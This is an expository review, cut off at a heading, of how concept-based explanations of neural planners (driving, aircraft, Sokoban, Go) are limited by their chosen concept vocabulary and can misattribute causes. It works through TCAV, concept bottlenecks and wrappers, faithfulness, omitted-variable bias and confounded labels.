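# Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Planners: How the Choice of Concepts Limits Them and How They Misattribute Causes

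## Neural planners, concepts and faithful explanations

A neural planner is a neural network that chooses what an agent does next, such as the path a self-driving car will follow for the next few seconds, the pitch and roll of an aircraft, or the next move in a puzzle. Engineers train these networks on examples or by trial and error instead of writing out rules, so there is no rule to look up when a car brakes on an empty road. Concept-based explanations try to explain such a decision by crediting it to one or more concepts. A *concept* is a property of a situation that people have a name for and can label in examples, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".

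Such an explanation can only use concepts from a predefined list, its *concept vocabulary*. When the real cause of a decision is missing from the list, the explanation is empty or wrong, and a listed concept that usually accompanies the real cause may well be named as the cause instead. *Misattribution* is attributing a decision to a concept that did not cause it.

### Two kinds of neural planner

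Many driving planners choose from a set of candidates. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe the recipe that the strongest of them share. The planner produces a finite set of candidate trajectories (a trajectory is a sequence of future positions), a scorer rates each one, and the planner outputs the one with the highest score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the rule as

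$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ stands for the sensor readings at time $t$, $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of candidates and $s$ for the score. (Driving papers often call $\mathcal{T}$ a "trajectory vocabulary". That is a list of paths and has nothing to do with a concept vocabulary.)

DriveIRL, from the robotaxi company Motional, was an early version that drove a real car in city traffic. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes its hand-written generator, which usually produces 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, ranging from a hard brake to a moderate acceleration. A safety filter removes the ones that fail its collision checks, and a small network scores the rest. Training raises the probability of the trajectory $\tau^*$ that a skilled human driver took, $P(\tau^*) = \exp r(\tau^*)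 / \sum_\tau \exp r(\tau)$, where $r$ is the network's score. Hu (2025) outlines a more recent Motional design in *Technical Speaking*. In that design, a network first encodes the whole scene as a long list of numbers, then uses that encoding to generate and rank the trajectories. Concept methods work on internal encodings of this sort.

Explaining why such a planner braked means explaining why a braking trajectory outscored the others, so the explanation is always a comparison. An explanation that covers only the scorer will miss cases where the filter removed a better path or the generator never proposed one. As Xu and colleagues point out, a planner with only poor candidates still returns the best of them.

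Other planners have no list of candidates to inspect. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, strengthening whatever behavior earns reward, and the result can be a network that turns each observation directly into an action. If it plans at all, the planning happens in its *activations*, the numbers that its units compute and pass on. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent like this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs three rounds of internal computation before every move, but it has no explicit model of how the puzzle works. (MuZero, a well-known game-playing system, does have a learned model of its environment, and searches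 through possible futures with it.)

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Whether a particular network meets that standard has to be investigated. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain an aircraft controller that was also trained by reinforcement learning. The controller issues pitch and roll commands to hold its position behind a lead aircraft. It may or may not plan in this stricter sense, but the problem of explaining it is much the same either way.

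### What goes on the list

Concepts are harder to choose for an agent that acts over time than for a photograph of a bird, where wing color and beak shape are fairly obvious candidates. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) proposed that a concept should be part of human knowledge of the task, relate to the agent's goal, and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" meets all three criteria. "Knight in A4" fails because by itself it has no relation to winning, and "higher Q-value" (the network's own estimate of future reward) fails because chess players don't think in those terms.

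Das and colleagues' scheme also has no concept for some moves, such as a pawn move that matters only because it allows a capture two moves later. They left these cases to future work. The gap is awkward for explaining planners, which exist to make moves like this.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

One way to connect concepts to a planner without changing it is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept's value from the network's internal activations. The researcher runs the network on many labeled situations and records the activations $g$ at some layer. Training then fits a weight vector $w_k$ for each possible value $k$, so that $w_k^\top g$ is highest for the correct value. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes of this kind in 2016.

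Here, the vocabulary consists of the concepts the researcher thinks to test. Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban agent would plan square by square, so they chose concepts such as the direction in which the next box will leave a given square (up, down, left, right or never). They didn't have to label anything by hand, because they let the agent finish the level and took the labels from its later moves.

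A probe shows that a network contains information about a concept. To measure how much the concept matters to the output, Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced a method called TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017).

1. An analyst collects examples of a concept, say photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations $f_l(x)$ at a chosen layer $l$.
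3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The *concept activation vector* $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing toward the striped examples.
4. For a new input $x$, the analyst computes how the network's output $h_k$ for some class $k$ (zebra, for instance) would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

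The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this sensitivity is positive. It ignores magnitude, so a weak influence counts as much as a strong one. For a planner, $h_k$ could be the score of a braking trajectory and $C$ the concept "close to cyclist". Any set of random pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The analyst names the concept and labels the data by choosing the pictures. Some of the original sets held only 30 images from a search engine.

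The sensitivity $S$ can be positive for a concept the network does not respond to. Suppose the output depends on the activations only through one direction $u$, so that $h(a) = u \cdot a$. Then $S = u \cdot v_C$, which is positive for every concept whose vector has a positive component along $u$. This can include a concept that only tends to occur alongside the one the network responds to. Kim and colleagues noted that related concepts, like brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular.

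### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* builds the vocabulary into the network. It is a layer of units, each trained to match a named concept, through which the whole decision must pass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea for modern networks and wrote the prediction as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$: $g$ turns the input into concept values, and $f$ sees only those values. One way to train both parts together is to minimize

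$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $c_j$ is the label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count against the task. With joint training, a unit can end up carrying information beyond the concept it is named for, a defect that researchers call *leakage*. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately, so that only the labels shape the concept units.

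This design needs its whole concept vocabulary, and labels for the training examples, before training starts. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays for which radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs. For bird photographs, they used a public dataset with 112 attributes. Its annotations were noisy, so they labelled by majority vote, giving every crow the label "black wings" if more than half of the crows in the data had them. Such labels describe the species and may not fit the bird in a particular photograph. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applied the design to driving, with concepts like "clear skies" placed between the camera image and the control output.

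Labels on this scale are expensive. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe newer approaches that use large language models to annotate the data, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mentions "label-free" and "post-hoc" variants that don't need a human to label every image. These approaches save a lot of work, but they also shift the judgment of what counts as an instance of a concept from a radiologist or a birder, often to another network.

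### Concept wrappers

If a planner already drives well, retraining it from scratch around a concept bottleneck is unattractive. A *concept wrapper* avoids this by adding a concept bottleneck and a new output layer to the trained network, whose other weights stay frozen. In Rountree and colleagues' version, information runs along a single chain, $X \to Z \to M \to \hat{Y}$. The frozen network turns the input $X$ into activations $Z$, a new encoder turns those into concept representations $M$, and the new output layer computes the action $\hat{Y}$ from $M$ alone. Each concept is a short vector. Its length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it is present, such as whether a left turn is gentle or sharp.

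The wrapper that has had the most attention is CW-Net, which researchers at MIT and Motional published in September 2026 after trying it in a self-driving car. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labeled with several concepts. The article doesn't specify who labeled them. At that scale, the labels seem far more likely to have come from a program run on driving logs than from people.

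Rountree and colleagues took their aircraft vocabulary from the language of military pilots: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb, dive. The terms for a car-racing game were "left", "right" and "straight". Such terms come very close to describing the action itself. "Climb" can track an upward pitch command almost perfectly without helping a pilot much to understand why the aircraft is climbing.

The wrapper's new output layer learns to reproduce good actions, and Rountree and colleagues state that the effects they measure are effects inside the wrapper. The explanation therefore covers the system that steers the car only if the wrapper does the steering. If the original planner steers while the wrapper runs alongside, the explanation describes an imitation instead of the planner itself.

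### Plausible and faithful

The vocabulary for judging explanations comes largely from research on language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that many papers had confused. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the decision. A faithful explanation of a planner's decision must therefore name the real cause of that decision.

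A case from Motional's tests shows how far apart the two can be. As Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, recounts, a test car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed that the cone was the reason. The assumption was perfectly plausible, but the car went on stopping after researchers took the cone away. CW-Net's display pointed to a stopped vehicle ahead, where there was none. To someone in the driver's seat this sounds like a broken display. Yet if the planner's internal activity did register a phantom vehicle and that produced the stop, as Tomov concludes, then the odd explanation was the faithful one. (Taking away the cone rules out the cone. It does not establish the phantom vehicle, which needs a test of its own.)

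Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already knew how the network reached its decision, they would not need an explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, though the highlights reflect nothing about how the system works.

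They also warned against taking a network's design as proof of faithfulness, a point on which the two wrapper papers differ. Eoin Kenny, the lead author on CW-Net, told MIT News that it is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", since its final layer receives only the concepts as input. Rountree and colleagues (Julie Shah of MIT is an author on both papers) object that in concept-based methods generally, a concept can activate alongside an action without having caused it. Both points can be true. Routing everything through the concept units guarantees that the units jointly produce the action, but not that the displayed unit made the difference or that it responds only to what its label names.

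Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness that could settle such disputes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommended asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular network and particular inputs, instead of asking for a yes or no.

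### Present, readable, used

Someone who attributes a planner's stop to the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" may be making any of three claims, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported another.

- The concept is present in the scene: a stopped vehicle really is ahead. A correct label settles this.
- A probe can read the concept from the network's activations. The probe's accuracy is the evidence, with the complication that a probe might work the concept out for itself. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw puzzle board, to see how much a probe could manage without the agent's help.
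- The network uses the concept: change the network's representation of it, and the decision changes.

Any of these can fail while another holds. In Tomov's account of the cone, the network registered a vehicle that was not in the scene. A concept can also be present and readable but have no effect on the output. Koh and colleagues describe a simple design in which this must happen. A network computes the concepts from the input and, on a separate branch, computes its answer from the same input. However accurate the concept readout is, overwriting it never changes the answer, because neither branch feeds into the other. Rountree and colleagues give a driving example in which a "passenger pickup" concept activates without affecting what the car does, though outside a busy hotel almost anyone would believe an explanation that cited it.

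Only an *intervention*, which changes one quantity while holding others fixed to see whether the decision changes, can establish that a planner uses a concept. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) distinguishes association from use with a ladder of three questions borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Labels and probes provide evidence about association, the subject of the first question, "What if I see?" Establishing use requires answering the second, "What if I do?", and asking about a particular past stop requires the third, "What if I had done?"

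Removing the cone was an intervention on the street, whereas overwriting a bottleneck unit is an intervention on the network. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with arthritis and swelling. Suppose the two are correlated, but making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. A network could still use swelling to predict arthritis, in which case swelling would cause the prediction without causing the disease. An explanation of a planner concerns the causes of the network's output.

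Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, test separately whether a planner uses a concept and whether using it helps. A vision-language model (a network that takes in images and produces text) generates factual claims about a driving scene. For each claim, they test whether it is true, whether it changes the car's path, and whether that change improves the driving. They also substitute claims from an unrelated scene, because changing the path might improve the driving regardless of what the claims are.

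All of these tests start from a list of concepts. An intervention can show whether a listed concept has an effect, but it cannot test one that is missing from the list. Rountree and colleagues explicitly assume that the vocabulary "captures the key factors driving the model's outputs".

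## What a fixed set of concepts can and cannot express, in theory

If the vocabulary leaves out a factor that the planner responds to, the planner may brake in one road scene and drive on in another even though the two scenes match on every listed concept. No explanation built from the list can account for that difference. Such an explanation can at most describe how hard the planner brakes, on average, in scenes with those concept values.

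To make this exact, let $B$ be the planner's braking strength, $C$ the values of all the listed concepts, and $g(C)$ any explanation that predicts the braking from them. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(B-g(C))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(B\mid C)\big] + E\big[(E[B\mid C]-g(C))^2\big].$$

The choice of $g$ affects only the second part, which is zero when $g(C)=E[B\mid C]$. The best explanation that the concepts allow is therefore the planner's average behavior given their values. No method limited to these concepts can explain how behavior varies among scenes with the same concept values. The average also depends on which scenes occur, so the best explanation may change if the same planner is moved to a city with different traffic.

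### Completeness

*Completeness* is how much of a network's behavior someone could reproduce from the concepts in the vocabulary alone. The best-known score comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*:

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}.$$

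Here $f$ is the whole network, $h$ is its upper layers, and $v_c(x)$ lists how strongly each concept is present in the input $x$. The function $g$ estimates the network's activations from those concept values, and $h$ then computes the output from the estimate. The numerator is the best accuracy that any choice of $g$ can reach, minus $a_r$, the accuracy of random guessing. The denominator is the full network's accuracy minus $a_r$. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best accuracy using the concepts is 80%, then completeness is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

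Since $y$ is the right answer, the score measures how much of the network's accuracy survives. For a planner this is slightly the wrong target, because people most want explanations of its mistakes. Putting the planner's own choice in place of $y$ fixes that. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the simplest case, with one concept $c$ and one decision $h$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The best recoverable accuracy is then

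$$\frac12 + \frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|E[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\,P(c(x)=\ell),$$

which contains nothing but the average decision with and without the concept. Say a stopped vehicle is ahead in half of all scenes, and the planner brakes in 90% of those and in 20% of the others. The conditional averages are $0.8$ and $-0.6$, and the formula gives 85%. Guessing "brakes" whenever the concept is present and "doesn't" otherwise gives the same figure.

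Completeness can jump from 0 to 1 when a single concept is added to a list. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is the exclusive-or of $m$ independent coin flips, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still only guess the output, so a vocabulary of $m-1$ flips has a completeness of 0, even though each flip is a cause of the output. Adding the last flip raises completeness to 1. TCAV can also miss concepts like these because it takes small steps along one concept at a time.

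When the score is low, users can label more concepts, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends, but a high score is harder to interpret.

### When the cause is missing

Suppose a planner's braking strength equals a single quantity $U$, the speed at which it is closing on the vehicle ahead. The vocabulary has only one concept, $C$, the brightness of the brake lights ahead. $U$ and $C$ are positively correlated, since the gap tends to shrink when the driver in front brakes. Suppose their correlation is 0.8, and both are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

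Regressing braking on $C$ gives a slope of $\mathrm{Cov}(C,B)/\mathrm{Var}(C) = 0.8$, and $C$ explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variance. But covering the lights of the car in front without changing its speed would lower $C$ and leave $U$ and the planner's braking unchanged. Someone who saw only the regression results could easily conclude, wrongly, that the planner brakes mostly because of brake lights.

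Adding $U$ to the list repairs the explanation. With both variables in the regression, the coefficients must satisfy

$$b_C + 0.8\,b_U = 0.8, \qquad 0.8\,b_C + b_U = 1,$$

and the only solution is $b_U = 1$, $b_C = 0$. The brake lights lose all their credit at once, although nothing about the planner or the data on $C$ has changed.

The output layer of a concept wrapper with only $C$ on its list would learn to brake with strength $0.8C$, so overwriting the $C$ unit would change the wrapper's braking. The explanation would therefore be faithful to the wrapper but wrong about the planner underneath. The wrapper's braking would also differ from the planner's, with an average squared error of 0.36. Leakage of information about $U$ into the $C$ unit would reduce that error, so training the wrapper to match the planner encourages leakage when a concept is missing.

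Statisticians call the general problem *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose braking depends on both quantities, $B = \beta C + \gamma U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is unrelated noise. A regression on $C$ alone then converges to

$$\beta + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,U)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}.$$

In the braking example, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.8$. For a longer list of concepts, the limit is $\beta + \Sigma_{CC}^{-1}\Sigma_{CU}\gamma$, where $\Sigma_{CC}$ holds the covariances among the listed concepts and $\Sigma_{CU}$ their covariances with the missing factor. The second term spreads the missing factor's effect over the listed concepts according to how well each helps to predict that factor. More data makes the estimates more precise but does not remove this error.

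The bias can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In an example from *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019), body mass rises with age and falls with physical training, but older people in the population considered train more. If the analysis omits age and the effect of age is large enough, training appears to increase body mass. The strength of a correlation does not limit the error either. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, point out that when two linearly related variables may have a hidden common cause, any correlation is compatible with any causal effect.

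The bias disappears if the missing factor has no effect ($\gamma = 0$) or does not correlate with any concept on the list ($\delta = 0$). When $\delta = 0$ but $\gamma$ is large, the explanation is incomplete, and a completeness score will reveal it. Correlation makes the problem hard to detect because it raises both the completeness score and the credit given to the wrong concept. In the braking example, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the share of variance explained from 64% to 90% and the false slope from 0.8 to 0.95.

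Adding concepts does not necessarily help either. Suppose the vocabulary gains nine more concepts like $C$, each correlated at 0.8 with closing speed and otherwise unrelated to the rest. Together the ten explain about 95% of the variance in braking, although none of them has any effect on it.

Something like this happens in real networks, though the evidence comes from language models. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) applies several methods for extracting concepts to classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For one of these classifiers, concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' method recovered 84% of its predictions, yet removing a concept changed that figure by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Directions from principal component analysis (a standard way to summarize data with fewer numbers) recovered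 85%, and removing one changed the figure by 0.01 points. The paper compares such concepts to ice cream sales, which rise and fall with sunburn because hot weather increases both.

The small effects may also arise because several concepts carry the same information, so removing any one of them changes little even when the network depends on what they share. Zhao and colleagues also measured the effects in a reconstruction of the network's activations rather than directly in the network. Still, their own method, trained to find concepts whose removal matters, recovered 89% of the predictions with an average change of 11 points. Concepts with a much larger effect therefore existed, but a search for completeness alone had not found them.

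### Confounded labels

The labels on the training examples can also bring in outside influences. An annotator judging a bird's color is looking at a photograph, and the light and background in it affect both the pixels and the annotation. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, model this with three equations:

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d,\qquad c = d + h(u),\qquad x = f_2(u,d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x.$$

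The right answer $y$ (the species) determines the true concepts $d$, apart from some noise. The hidden confounder $u$ shifts the recorded labels $c$ away from $d$ and also affects the image $x$, so a network that learns to predict $c$ from $x$ will partly learn to predict $u$. The term $f_3(y)$ represents incompleteness, meaning that the species can affect the image in ways the concepts don't capture.

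Their remedy is a technique from econometrics, the *instrumental variable*: a quantity related to the one of interest but independent of the confounder. Here the species serves as the instrument. Averaging the labels over all pictures of a species gives

$$E[c\mid y] = f_1(y) + \text{constant},$$

and the confounder has dropped out. The remaining steps are to train a network to predict these averages from the image and then to predict the species from the result.

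Bahadori and Heckerman tested the ordinary procedure on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts, and it stayed biased however many examples they added. Their correction brought the estimates closer to the truth. When they built the data so that the confounder and the species acted in separate directions, the correction recovered the truth fully, given enough examples.

They also tried the method on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, this time with all 312 attributes. For more than a third of the attributes, the image predicted the annotation better than the species did, which suggests that annotators were responding to something besides the bird. The largest gaps all involved color. One annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely green-backed, apparently because of reflections and the tint of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for the species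 was 0.12, and the corrected network gave 0.11. The corrected network also had the right species among its top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%.

It would be difficult to carry this over to driving. The method needs a confounder that is independent of the right answer, which is reasonable for the tint of a photograph and the species of the bird. Rain obscures the camera's view *and* gives a planner good reason to slow down. The direction of causation is a problem as well, since being a cormorant gives a bird its black back, but braking does not put a stopped vehicle on the road. Averaging over a class also erases real exceptions, much as Koh and colleagues' majority vote did. And although Bahadori and Heckerman show that their correction can work with an incomplete vocabulary, it cleans up the concepts on the list without supplying the missing ones. (To find out how much is missing,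 they suggest training an unrestricted network on whatever the concepts fail to predict.)

### Concepts that are too coarse

A vocabulary can cover everything that matters and still mislead, because one of its concepts merges things that have different effects. The standard example is total cholesterol. It combines two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical version with these numbers:

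| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium", the patient's risk of heart disease could be 0.1 or 0.8, depending on whether HDL or LDL is high. In a hypothetical population where 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, the average risk among people with a medium total is about 0.61. That is the best prediction anyone can make from the total alone, but it is wrong for every patient it covers. A randomized trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would give one definite answer with no sign that another diet reaching the same total could have had the opposite effect. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts a real case in which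 some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it.

"Approaching stopped vehicle" may well be a concept of this sort. A planner should wait behind a car stopped at a red light but steer around a double-parked delivery van. If the concept covers both cases, its effect on braking is ambiguous, as is the effect of total cholesterol on the heart.

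*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves exactly when a merged variable has one definite effect, for variables that are weighted averages of parts with linear effects. If people can change the parts in any way, the average has a definite effect only if every part has the same effect. If the parts always change by the same amount, the average always has a definite effect, equal to the weighted average of the parts' effects. For example, if two equally weighted parts have effects 0 and 2, there are several ways to raise their average by 1. Raising both parts by 1 increases the average outcome by 1. Raising only the second part by 2 increases it by 2, and raising only the first by 2 leaves it unchanged.

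The vector for "approaching stopped vehicle" mixes red-light queues and delivery vans in fixed proportions set by the labeled examples. Pushing a planner's activations along this vector changes both together, so the resulting change in braking is a real causal effect of that particular mixture. A vector trained on other examples might have a different effect. Comparing scenes in which the concept happens to be present with scenes in which it is absent is no safer. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) shows that an aggregate can seem to have an effect when none of its parts has any, if "intervening" on it means waiting for the desired value to occur in the data.

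Holding other variables fixed, the usual remedy for confounding, does not work here. As Dong (2022) explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, an analyst who holds one part of a total fixed while changing the total can only change the other part, and so has in effect stopped using the total. When the parts differ too much, Dong recommends replacing the total with its parts. But he thinks some ambiguity can be worth tolerating, because coarse variables are easier to measure, make causal models simpler, and bring out patterns across many cases.

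In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward treated this as part of a wider *problem of variable choice*, the question of which quantities a causal explanation should mention. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists Woodward's seven criteria, several of which are useful for judging a concept vocabulary. A good variable has unambiguous effects when someone manipulates it, which total cholesterol does not. Someone should also be able to change it independently of the other variables, which rules out a concept like "climb" if it merely restates the pitch command. Its causal relationships should also hold when background conditions change.

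Rice objects that scientists can seldom choose so freely. The available measurements, data and modeling techniques limit the options first, and other considerations select from what is left. This seems true of driving, where a concept that a program can label from millions of logged scenes will be chosen well before one that needs an expert to watch each clip. The resulting explanation can then be no better than the best one that uses easily labeled concepts.

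There may be no single correct list of concepts. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result of Spirtes showing that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's theory either cannot favor high-level explanations over low-level ones or favors ones so high-level that they are nearly vacuous. For a planner, an example would be "it braked because the situation called for braking." The choice among several good vocabularies may depend partly on an engineer's purpose, but no choice makes the brake lights a cause of the braking, because covering them leaves the braking unchanged.

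### Detecting an insufficient vocabulary

A method that explains by choosing from a fixed list of concepts will always choose something, unless it is designed to be able to return no explanation. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method with this option for agents that plan a sequence of actions. The user proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, and the system uses concepts the user has supplied to explain why the alternative fails or has a higher total action cost.

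One test case comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. A simulator shows that walking left fails at that point. To explain the failure, the system looks for a missing *precondition*, a concept that must be true for the action to work but is false in this state.

1. It begins with every listed concept that is absent from the failing state. Negations such as "no skull on the left" count as concepts too.
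2. It samples other game states by taking random walks from the states in the two plans.
3. Whenever the action succeeds in a sampled state, it discards all candidates that are absent there, since the action evidently doesn't need them.
4. If candidates remain when the sampling ends, it offers one as the explanation. If none remain, it reports that the list of concepts is incomplete.

A similar search explains why an alternative's cost is too high. It looks for the smallest sets of concepts that guarantee a high enough cost, as in "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500". If even the full list can't account for the difference in cost, the system again reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

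The detectors that recognize concepts in game states make occasional errors, and a single error in step 3 can discard the right answer. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this happen, and sometimes it emptied the list. They therefore replaced outright elimination with probabilities. If $q$ is the prior probability that a concept is *not* a precondition and $p$ is how often the concept is present in general, then seeing the action succeed with the concept present changes $q$ to

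$$\frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-q)}.$$

One such observation raises the probability that a concept is a precondition from $q = 0.5$ to 0.83 if the concept is present in 20% of all states. If it is present in 95% of states, the probability rises only to 0.51, because the concept would probably have been there anyway.

In the tests, the search found the correct precondition or cost rule every time. Its confidence averaged about 0.5 for three of the four failed *Montezuma's Revenge* plans, because the preconditions were common ones like "no skull on the left". Its confidence exceeded 0.99 for the cost rules in two modified versions of Sokoban. The Sokoban vocabularies came from students who played the game and then described what they thought mattered for particular actions. Six students produced 25 usable concepts for one version and seven produced 38 for the other, and both lists contained the concept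 that governed the cost of pushing a box.

So the right concept was always on the list, and these tests provide little evidence of how reliably the system detects a missing one. In principle, detection can fail when a listed concept stands in for the missing one, as in the braking example. Suppose the true precondition is not on the list, but some listed concept is absent from the failing state and happens to be present in every sampled state where the action works. That concept survives the elimination, so the system raises no alarm and gives the user a plausible but wrong explanation. Sampling more widely helps, because a coincidence that holds near one plan may not hold elsewhere. Wider sampling is easy in a game simulator but much harder on a road.

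These explanations also concern the rules of the task. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons soundly from its model of the game, and they query that model to find why the user's plan would fail. They don't examine which internal activity led a network to choose its plan. A network could avoid the skull for an irrelevant reason, and the system would still correctly explain that the user's plan fails because it walks into the skull.

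People did find the explanations useful. In one experiment, 19 of 20 participants preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action failed. The preference was weaker for explanations of cost (16 of 20 in the main results, but 14 in the appendix). In another experiment, participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Those who saw the missing precondition after a mistake finished in 44 seconds on average. Those who saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions that matter most to a trained agent, took 134 seconds, even though the highlighted area always included the switch, because the map didn't show what the switch was for.

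### The case for human concepts

All the errors above come from limiting explanations to a short list of familiar terms. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a complete vocabulary always exists when the relevant states and actions are finite in number, because each state can be given its own concept. Such a vocabulary expresses everything the agent does, but explanations need a shorter list because nobody could use the complete one. A passenger deciding whether to take the wheel needs to know that there is a stopped vehicle, which a label like "scene 48,112" wouldn't tell them.

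Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that people need symbols to understand an AI system's explanations and to give it advice, whether or not the system needs symbols for its own reasoning. A user who learns that the agent's model requires a switch to be on can object that the switch is broken, but has no comparable way to object to a pattern of activations.

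This is a good reason to deliver explanations in human concepts, but not to expect a planner's decisions to fit them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. They propose coining new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and some for machine concepts that people should learn. They demonstrate the idea with two words that give people better control over a language model, one for the length of its answers and one for making them more varied. Explaining a planner would more often require finding a factor that the network uses and teaching people to recognize it.

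How much the two positions differ in practice depends on what is missing. Closing speed is an ordinary idea that someone forgot to list, and asking a few drivers would probably have identified it, as asking students did for Sokoban. Asking won't help if the missing factor has no name, but people can learn new terms when they have a use for them. Fighter pilots, for example, presumably had to learn the term "lag pursuit", which most people don't know.

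## Tests of networks that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck seems to rule out misattribution. If every decision has to pass through units with names such as "cyclist" and "stopped vehicle", nothing else can have produced the decision, so reading those units should explain it.

The first half of this argument is right. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent with a concept bottleneck. When the experimenters replaced the agent's assigned concept with each of five alternatives in 500 positions, the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. They also replaced the moves chosen under particular concepts with random ones. Doing this for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo by 9.4 percentage points, while doing it for a concept active in only 15.4% of positions lowered the win rate by 48.2 points.

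But that second concept is labeled C16, and the experiment shows that it matters a great deal without showing what it represents. Even a name like "cyclist" would not establish what it represents.

### What a unit can carry besides its concept

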